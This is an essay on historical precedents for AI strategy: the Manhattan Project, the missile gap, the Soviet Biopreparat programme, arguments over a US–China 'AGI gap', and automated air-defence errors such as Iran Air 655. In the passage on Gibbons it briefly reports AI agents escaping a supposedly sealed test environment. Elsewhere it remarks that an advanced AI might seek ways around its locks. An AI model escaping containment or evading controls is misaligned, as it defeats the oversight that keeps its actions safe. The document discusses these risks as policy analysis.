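| Access to weapons makes failures worse | Automated air defence and missile warning; language models in simulated crises | A machine's error leads towards an attack and people struggle to stop it |
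| States can secure and restrain AI | The Manhattan Project; plans for a state-led AGI project; the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons | Governments prevent theft, or accept limits while rivals could still gain by continuing |

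## The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is cited both by people who want governments to lead AI development and by people who fear that. It is the best-known case of a state taking over a new science for war, and its history bears on whether rivals respond to each other, how haste and secrecy affect safety, and whether a government can keep a dangerous technology to itself.

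### From Einstein's letter to an army project

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because he foresaw its use in weapons. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939.

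Little happened for two years. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant to the physicists was $6,000. British scientists supplied the decisive argument in 1941, when they calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Roosevelt then backed a much larger programme, and in 1942 the US Army took charge of it under General Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon.

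The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In 1944 it took up 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, but most of the money went to the factories in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium-235 and plutonium.

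Groves divided the work into compartments, so people learned only what their own jobs required. Most of the factory workers did not know what they were making, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Harry Truman learned the details nearly two weeks after he became president in April 1945. Oppenheimer won an exception for his scientists, who could not solve their problems without discussing them across groups.

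This secrecy created at least one serious hazard. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the Tennessee plant and found workers storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, who got permission to explain the physics to the engineers, and they changed their methods. Critics of classified AI programmes can fairly cite this case, although insiders found the fault in time.

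The evidence on haste is mixed too. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports field in December 1942 because the building planned for it outside the city was late. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. But the scientists took the worst danger seriously. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Compton thought "these bombs must never be made" if the risk proved real, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the air would lose heat too quickly for the fire to spread, and the work continued.

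Groves kept the secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, an ally. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed designs from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Guards, censorship and isolated sites did not stop people with legitimate access and a political motive. A government that took over an AI laboratory would face the same problem.

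### Germany gives up and the project continues

In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and other physicists and concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. Germany continued small-scale reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The Allies did not find this out for more than two years. In November 1944 an intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. Some doubt remained, and in December the American agent Moe Berg attended a Heisenberg lecture in Zurich with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Rehman (2025) opens *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, a history of the contest for scientific talent, with this scene.

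By then American officials had considered other uses for the weapon. The committee that supervised Groves had discussed targets in May 1943 and favoured a Japanese fleet. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler, and he left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. He is usually described as the only scientist to resign from the project on moral grounds.

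In 1985 Rotblat wrote that many colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, examined the makers' reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and found them "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers give today. The fact that only one person resigned is strong evidence that people rarely leave such a project when its original purpose disappears. Those who stayed may still have had another good reason, since the war with Japan was killing thousands of people a week.

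### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Compton told his Chicago staff, and within ten days seven of them, including Szilard, had written a reply. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) explained that they had worked so fast on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one. With Germany defeated, they were more worried about what would follow the war.

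The Franck Report first rejected the idea that the United States could stay safe by keeping its discoveries secret. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. The West also could not prevent a Soviet bomb by buying up all the uranium, because the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had its own. A larger stock of bombs would not bring safety either, since a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Political scientists named this problem the security dilemma several years later.

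The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries accepted controls. The report argued that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust needed for such an offer.

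The Franck Report made a second argument for readers who thought agreement was hopeless. If a race was inevitable, the report argued, the United States should delay its start, because the country needed another five or six years to build a large stockpile. Rivals should be left to enter the race "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the bomb worked.

The forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the argument for delay depended on secrecy, and holding back the bomb would not have kept it secret from Stalin because spies had already revealed it.

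Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The army classified and altered the Franck Report. The scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and a censor changed those words to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". Szilard's later petition to Truman, with 70 signatures, never reached him. Secrecy kept the few informed people from raising a question of enormous public importance outside the government.

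The project's cost added to its momentum. In May 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want results for the $2 billion spent. The Franck Report anticipated this argument and replied that the United States had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, and that the public would understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies.

### Why international control failed

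Public debate on the bomb could begin only after Hiroshima. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that within days Freda Kirchwey, editor of a left-wing American magazine, called for a powerful international body to control the bomb. The physicist J. D. Bernal rejected Truman's idea that the United States should act as trustee of the new force.

In March 1946 a State Department group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a detailed plan, much of it Oppenheimer's work. The group thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could lawfully run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that someone was secretly diverting material to bombs. The group proposed that an international authority own the mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and its discovery would give other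 countries time to react.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and then agree on controls. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two test bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

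The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Historians disagree on whether better terms could have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it. The two countries did not sign their first important nuclear limit, a partial test ban, until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. This history does not support the defenders' hope that governments will restrain a technology while a rival could still gain from it.

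### A model and a warning

American officials now invoke the project to promise victory. The Energy Department announced that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, and a congressional commission has called for a similar programme to build AGI. Kadish (2026), in *Protecting America's Future*, uses Einstein's letter to defend President Trump's AI strategy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws a different lesson, that China is succeeding because it attends to talent and funds research steadily, as the United States once did.

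The project proves that a state can concentrate scientists and industry on a hard problem and solve it within a few years. But it had unusual advantages. European dictatorships had driven some of the world's best physicists to America, and in wartime no private employer could outbid the government for them. Germany had also dropped out of the race before Groves took command. The project is therefore poor evidence that a crash programme can beat a determined competitor.

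Critics see the Manhattan Project as a mistaken race. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which compares the project with the later "missile gap", argues that better intelligence on Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for it. The article also argues that the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. There is good evidence for the second point. American and British secrecy alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that their journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies supplied further information, and Stalin expanded a small wartime programme after Hiroshima.

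It is much harder to say what would have happened without the project. Fission was public knowledge from 1939, and some state would probably have built a bomb eventually. The scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when they had no way to check whether Germany was building one. The better-founded criticism is that officials had no plan for stopping the project if that fear proved false.

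### How far AI resembles the bomb

In 1945 nuclear fission had one important military use, and governments could restrict access to most of the technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) calls fission's military applications "relatively bounded". Armed forces can use AI for nearly anything from budgeting to targeting, and civilians can use it just as widely. A government could not restrict frontier AI as tightly as it did the bomb without depriving the economy of it, and no single test would show that one country "had" it and another did not. People who expect superintelligence would object that an AI able to improve itself might create a clear divide between the countries that have it and those that don't.

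The next difference is ownership. Companies ran much of the Manhattan Project, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plants and the product. The economic historian Adam Tooze considers this difference the main reason the analogy fails. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's observation that ending the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping AI could, because so much private money now depends on it. Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order, while a president who wanted to halt AI would have to overcome opposition from investors as well as generals. Private ownership therefore adds another source of the momentum that critics fear.

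Bombs also need a scarce material that inspectors can weigh and track. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which took an enormous factory to produce. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, cites this dependence on a trackable material as one of its main objections to copying nuclear controls for AI. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them. But training a frontier model still takes many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, so the analogy works fairly well for the making of new models but badly for the control of existing ones. An authority on the Acheson–Lilienthal pattern might supervise large data centres, but it could not recover model weights once they were stolen.

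The bomb's designers knew what they were trying to build. From 1941 they could estimate how much uranium they needed, and a successful explosion would confirm that the design worked. Los Alamos still had to abandon its first plutonium design in 1944, because reactor-made plutonium would have detonated too early in it. But with a fixed goal, Groves could pay for several methods at once and keep those that worked. AI developers have no agreed definition of AGI and no theory that predicts how much computing it needs. Money may still help, as it has with larger models, but DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative fell short of its goals despite its funding.

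Finally, an atomic bomb can go off by accident, but it cannot look for a way around its locks, as an advanced AI might. Bethe could also use known physics to calculate the chance of igniting the atmosphere, whereas nobody can do a comparable calculation for loss of control over an advanced AI. The United States could control the bomb it built and had a monopoly for four years, but the first country to build a superintelligence might not be able to control it.

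### Gibbons on command and safety

Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear arms control, focuses on this last difference. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the military affairs outlet War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) complains that nuclear comparisons have come to dominate AI policy while people overlook what they imply about authority and safety. She compares an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of a few companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions. Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an illegal order, but few comparable checks restrain company executives. She concludes that only regulation covering every developer can reduce the risk.

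She then discusses "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear states guard their weapons closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as possible. Her example is the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment. She wants stricter test environments, delayed releases for the most capable models and tight limits on AI that improves itself.

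Gibbons is convincing on surety. Guards and locks are meant to stop outsiders and disloyal employees, but the agents found their own way out. Her contrast between presidents and executives is weaker as a defence of state control, because elected leaders provide oversight only if they and the public know what is going on. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, yet voters knew nothing about it, most of Congress had no say in it and the vice-president did not know its details.

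### Electricity as a rival comparison

Ding and Dafoe think electricity is a better precedent than the atomic bomb for AI's military effects. They class both AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread through the whole economy and depend on many other inventions to become useful. They argue that such technologies change armed forces over decades, through many small improvements rather than one weapon, and also by raising industrial output. In their view, the countries that gain most have a broad civilian industry and many trained engineers.

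The history of military electrification shows how slowly armed forces can adopt a new technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from a central position. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains feared losing their independence to headquarters on land.

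Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test the role of industry. The Russian army promoted electrical research and had skilled specialists in naval mines, but the country had few electrical engineers and imported vital parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to its radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war.

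This is persuasive evidence against the belief that one secret laboratory could decide the military balance. If AI resembles electricity, a country gains more from many competent engineers than from a few brilliant researchers, and it could weaken its own armed forces if government control slowed civilian use. Ding and Dafoe admit that one historical case proves little in general and that electricity had nothing like AI's autonomy.

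They are less convincing on timing. Counting from the advances of the early 2010s, they suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The Pentagon's quick adoption of commercial models suggests a faster pace, though reorganising its forces around them may take far longer. Even if an army needs thirty years to make good use of AI, it could suffer a theft or a loss of control in the first five. The history of the bomb is the more useful guide to those dangers.

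## The missile gap and the Soviet biological weapons programme

During the Cold War, the United States twice had to judge the Soviet Union on poor information, as scientists had done earlier when they feared a German bomb. In the late 1950s it wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In the 1970s and 1980s it failed to see how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

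### Forecasts of a Soviet lead

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched the first satellite. American nuclear forces then consisted mostly of bombers at a limited number of bases. A committee appointed by President Eisenhower warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy those bombers on the ground. The Soviet Union could then attack without fear of retaliation, or use the threat of an attack to win concessions. Late that year the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

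These forecasts rested on little evidence. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history, describe analysts who could follow launches at the Soviet test range but could not confirm a single operational missile site anywhere else. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, which had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests, noted that there had been only 25 and concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The intelligence agencies accepted this but still forecast at least 140 launchers by mid-1961, because they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of a missile it kept testing.

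Air Force intelligence officers thought that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and that American spy planes had not flown over the right places. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of about 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and he could find no sign of them. His colleagues lowered their forecasts only slowly. At the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said this was because nearly everyone in American intelligence believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first, and a few dozen missiles would not have been enough for that.

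The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He may have known how well the bluff was working, because a US Army officer with access to the secret estimates was spying for Moscow.

### What the photographs showed

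The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. That August the United States recovered its first usable film from a Corona satellite. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the CIA, told them that Khrushchev's great missile force was practically non-existent. Analysts identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs from June and July and saw nothing at many of the places they had suspected.

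The table gives successive American estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have ready in mid-1961. The main figure in the last row is instead for September itself. The estimates come from Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

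| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | low end of that range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | agreed with main estimate | about 50 |

The true number in mid-1961 was four. The United States had about 40 ICBMs of its own.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, was working on nuclear war plans for the RAND Corporation. He told The Real News that in August of that year the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. A month later, he said, someone in the Pentagon showed him a new estimate of four, which he was not cleared to see. The declassified September estimate is less exact, because analysts thought they had good coverage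 of just over half the likely deployment areas and allowed for sites they might have missed. According to Parkinson and Potter, the figure of four comes from analysis later in the 1960s. Ellsberg may have remembered the number of missiles at one site, or seen a different paper.

Ellsberg's main inference doesn't depend on that detail. He reasoned that if the Soviets had wanted to disarm the United States, they would have built as many missiles as possible in the few years when American bombers were exposed. They chose not to, so he concluded that the picture of Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons" was wrong. More mundane explanations for that choice also don't fit a country racing for a first strike. According to the September estimate, the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and Moscow preferred to wait for a better one. The historian Tim Naftali, who has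 worked with Soviet records, told the JFK Library audience that Khrushchev also wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods.

### Who gained from the error

A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, most of which would belong to the Air Force. Ellsberg recalled Air Force colleagues who called the Army and Navy's low estimates treasonous because they suspected the other services of trying to hold down the Air Force's budget. Claims of a missile gap also helped Democrats. Senator John F. Kennedy, running for president in October 1960, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. In a later White House recording, Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread the myth.

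The fear of a missile gap had some basis, so the affair was not simply a fraud. The Soviets were threatening West Berlin and behaving as though they were ahead, and before reconnaissance satellites nobody could prove they were bluffing. Kennedy argued that if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security". But politicians often presented estimates of what the Soviets could build as forecasts of what they would build. The Pentagon did not give Congress an estimate of the probable Soviet force, rather than the possible one, until January 1960, and senators then accused it of changing the measure to hide the danger.

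### The American build-up and Soviet choices

Kennedy sped up the missile programmes soon after taking office and kept to his plans when new estimates showed no missile gap. Officials defended this as a hedge in case the Soviets built a large force later. Ellsberg told The Real News that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought about 400 missiles would be enough to devastate the Soviet Union but feared that Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The United States built 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. When officials reviewed the programme in light of the new estimates, they asked whether 1,000 was enough but not whether it was too many.

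In October 1961 the Pentagon's deputy chief, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was far ahead, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. He had few ICBMs but, by the September estimate, 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles that could reach Europe but not America. In 1962 he sent missiles of this kind to Cuba, partly to protect its government and partly to reduce the American advantage. Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*, a textbook account, also says that the Soviets stepped up their ICBM programme because they feared the American build-up was meant for a first strike. The State Department has published an estimate of 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964. The Soviet Union overtook the United States around 1970.

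Soviet engineers had been working on the next missile since about 1958, and Penkovsky had warned that many missiles would eventually follow, so the Americans did not create this programme. But the American build-up gave Soviet leaders a good reason to want more missiles, and to want them sooner. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it began with a mistaken estimate.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake. In 1964 they reported no evidence of a Soviet build-up, and in 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*.

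### Biopreparat

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

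The Soviet armed forces already had a biological weapons programme, and the government expanded it after signing the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded Leonid Brezhnev's government that Soviet biology was falling behind the West and that the new science of genetic engineering had military value. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. The defence ministry paid for much of its work and set its secret tasks. Some of its institutes did produce medicines, so the cover story was partly true. Managers gave employees different explanations of the work according to their clearance. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

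In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Doctors had to treat the victims without knowing what had happened. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the treaty but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the story about meat plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse and found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The case strongly supports the claim that secrecy hides faults, since officials hid the danger even from the people at risk.

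Satellites were much less useful for detecting biological weapons work than for counting missiles, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look the same from above. The West learned how large Biopreparat was from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme in private, and in 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied any weapons work and restricted what they could see. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States and described the programme in detail. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until 1992. Later Russian governments denied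 it again, and outsiders have never inspected the main military laboratories.

Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet inspection of American sites and found the old weapons facilities derelict or in civilian use. His superiors still wanted a report to the contrary.

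The Soviet Union spent nearly twenty years competing with an American programme that had closed, though it had some grounds for suspecting that the programme continued. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA employees had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, later wrote that US agencies had used a double agent in the late 1960s to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Soviet generals and scientists also had money and careers at stake, so their belief in a hidden programme may have been partly an excuse.

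### Belfield's warning about an AGI gap

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a lesson for AI from the missile gap and the Manhattan Project. In both cases, some of the cleverest people of their generation believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. They urged their government into a crash programme, but the enemy turned out not to have one, and the main result was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner. Belfield fears that people who build AGI or worry about its safety will one day persuade themselves of an "AGI gap" with China. They might then call for a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If China were not racing, the United States would have needlessly hurried towards AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

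He doesn't claim that every race is imaginary, and he thinks the atomic scientists were right to act on what they knew at the start. He advises establishing that a rival has a crash programme before starting one. He also warns experts to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy. In the 1950s secret estimates misled the people who had access to them, and classification later kept the correction from most of Ellsberg's colleagues. He reminds scientists that governments cannot run such a programme without them, so they should not give up their influence easily. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a version of the argument for policymakers, which adds that AI may be especially prone to false alarms. It cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist.

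Belfield's history needs some correction. Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955, two years before the missile gap scare, and the first American ICBM was ready in September 1959. Fear of a gap probably affected how many missiles the United States built more than when it built them. Belfield also chose cases in which the fear was false. Governments have also underestimated threats, as American analysts did with the Soviet build-up in 1964, and two or three famous mistakes cannot show how often alarms are false.

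Biopreparat is the harder objection. The United States gave up biological weapons, signed a treaty and saw no conclusive proof of a Soviet violation for seventeen years, while the Soviet Union was expanding its programme. If Americans had taken the lack of proof as evidence of Soviet restraint, they would have been wrong every year until 1989. A Chinese government that wanted AGI could likewise sign an agreement and keep developing it in secret.

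The objection shows that restraint can be exploited, but not that the United States should have raced. American leaders had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and their restraint did them little harm in the end. People who expect AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage would say that the same mistake about AI could be fatal. But Biopreparat also supports Belfield's argument, because Soviet leaders had misjudged their rival. Anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city.

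### How to tell the two situations apart

A lack of evidence for a suspected programme is informative only if the programme would have to leave traces. Inlow's argument was sound because nobody can deploy 500 huge missiles without railways, launch sites and a large number of builders. The same argument would have failed for Biopreparat, which needed only laboratories and factories of a kind that every industrial country has.

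A large AGI project falls between the missiles and the biological weapons programme in how easily other governments could detect it. They have a fair chance of noticing its data centres, but they could not tell from outside whether a data centre was training an AGI or answering customers' questions. Total spending is a poor guide for the same reason. The United States and China may each already spend a larger share of their economic output on AI than the Manhattan Project took, but much of that spending is on ordinary commercial services.

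Evidence of purpose would have to come from elsewhere. A government starting a crash programme would probably take chips away from commercial firms, move leading researchers into closed institutes and stop them from publishing. Spies and defectors can reveal what cannot be seen from outside, as Penkovsky and Pasechnik did. A rival's boasts and denials are both weak evidence, because it may want to seem stronger or weaker than it is. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength, and Brezhnev's government hid its biological weapons programme.

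### Is China racing to AGI?

Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that this is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's. That month, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025, mostly for the same purposes. Liang has said that DeepSeek's main problem is a shortage of advanced chips rather than money. These Chinese firms are competing hard, but they have less computing power than the American leaders.

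In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it told ministries and provinces to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services, with the aim of having AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 90 percent of the economy's target areas by 2030. The plan sets no date for AGI and creates no central project to build it. The PLA's purchases are a reason for concern about military AI, but they provide little evidence about China's plans for AGI.

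Chinese developers also continue to publish technical papers and release the weights of many strong models, whereas silence in physics journals revealed the Manhattan Project. A government that had put its best people to work on a secret race for AGI would be very unlikely to let their firms share so much of what they learn. This openness does not rule out a separate secret effort, and there are signs of tighter control, including reports in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

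The most serious doubt is about China's methods rather than its secrecy. William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have argued that China is pursuing general intelligence in several ways, including brain-inspired computing and AI that learns through robots. The state supports some of this work, for example at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. If one of these approaches succeeded with modest computing power, foreign analysts who count chips might miss it, much as satellite images failed to reveal the purpose of Biopreparat. So far the most capable models have come from large-scale training, so this possibility is worth watching but doesn't yet justify a crash programme.

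The published evidence suggests that China is more like the Soviet Union of the missile gap than the Soviet Union that built Biopreparat. This judgement is only about a current state programme, and the situation could change quickly. The Soviets went from four ICBM launchers to 91 in the two years after the missile gap closed, and a Chinese government that changed its mind could take over data centres that Chinese companies have already built.

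## Accidents and false alarms in automated defence systems

People who operate air defences and missile-warning systems may have only a few minutes to decide whether a threat is real, whereas American intelligence took about four years to establish that there was no missile gap. Official inquiries and later histories document three such rapid decisions in detail: the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Army's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the response to a false Soviet warning of nuclear attack in 1983.

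### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which combines radar, computers and missiles. At 9:47 an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

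Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct those minutes for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The first mistake involved "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a device that sends a coded reply when a radar challenges it. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. One operator briefly saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, and for almost 90 seconds he left it pointed at Bandar Abbas, where it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the airliner was an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's main display.

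An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show that he had heard. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), a sailor had already looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because the plane had left 27 minutes late. By the time the ship fired, what the crew believed about the aircraft differed from the computer's data in every important respect.

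| | Ship's computer at launch | Crew's report after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only | Mode II, with the F-14 code |

Nobody has fully explained the imaginary descent. Navy medical experts told Fogarty that a petty officer who was sure of an attack may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Cox's more mechanical explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet descending far away, and that Rogers asked about the old number. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. But his timeline shows that someone on the *Vincennes* briefly selected the old number, and that the aircraft carrying it was flying at 448 knots, very close to the incorrect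 speed the crew reported.

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time a gun jammed and the ship heeled over in a hard turn. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", the adviser testified, referring to colleagues he considered reliable. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might have held his fire if he had used only the computer's information. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering radio warnings.

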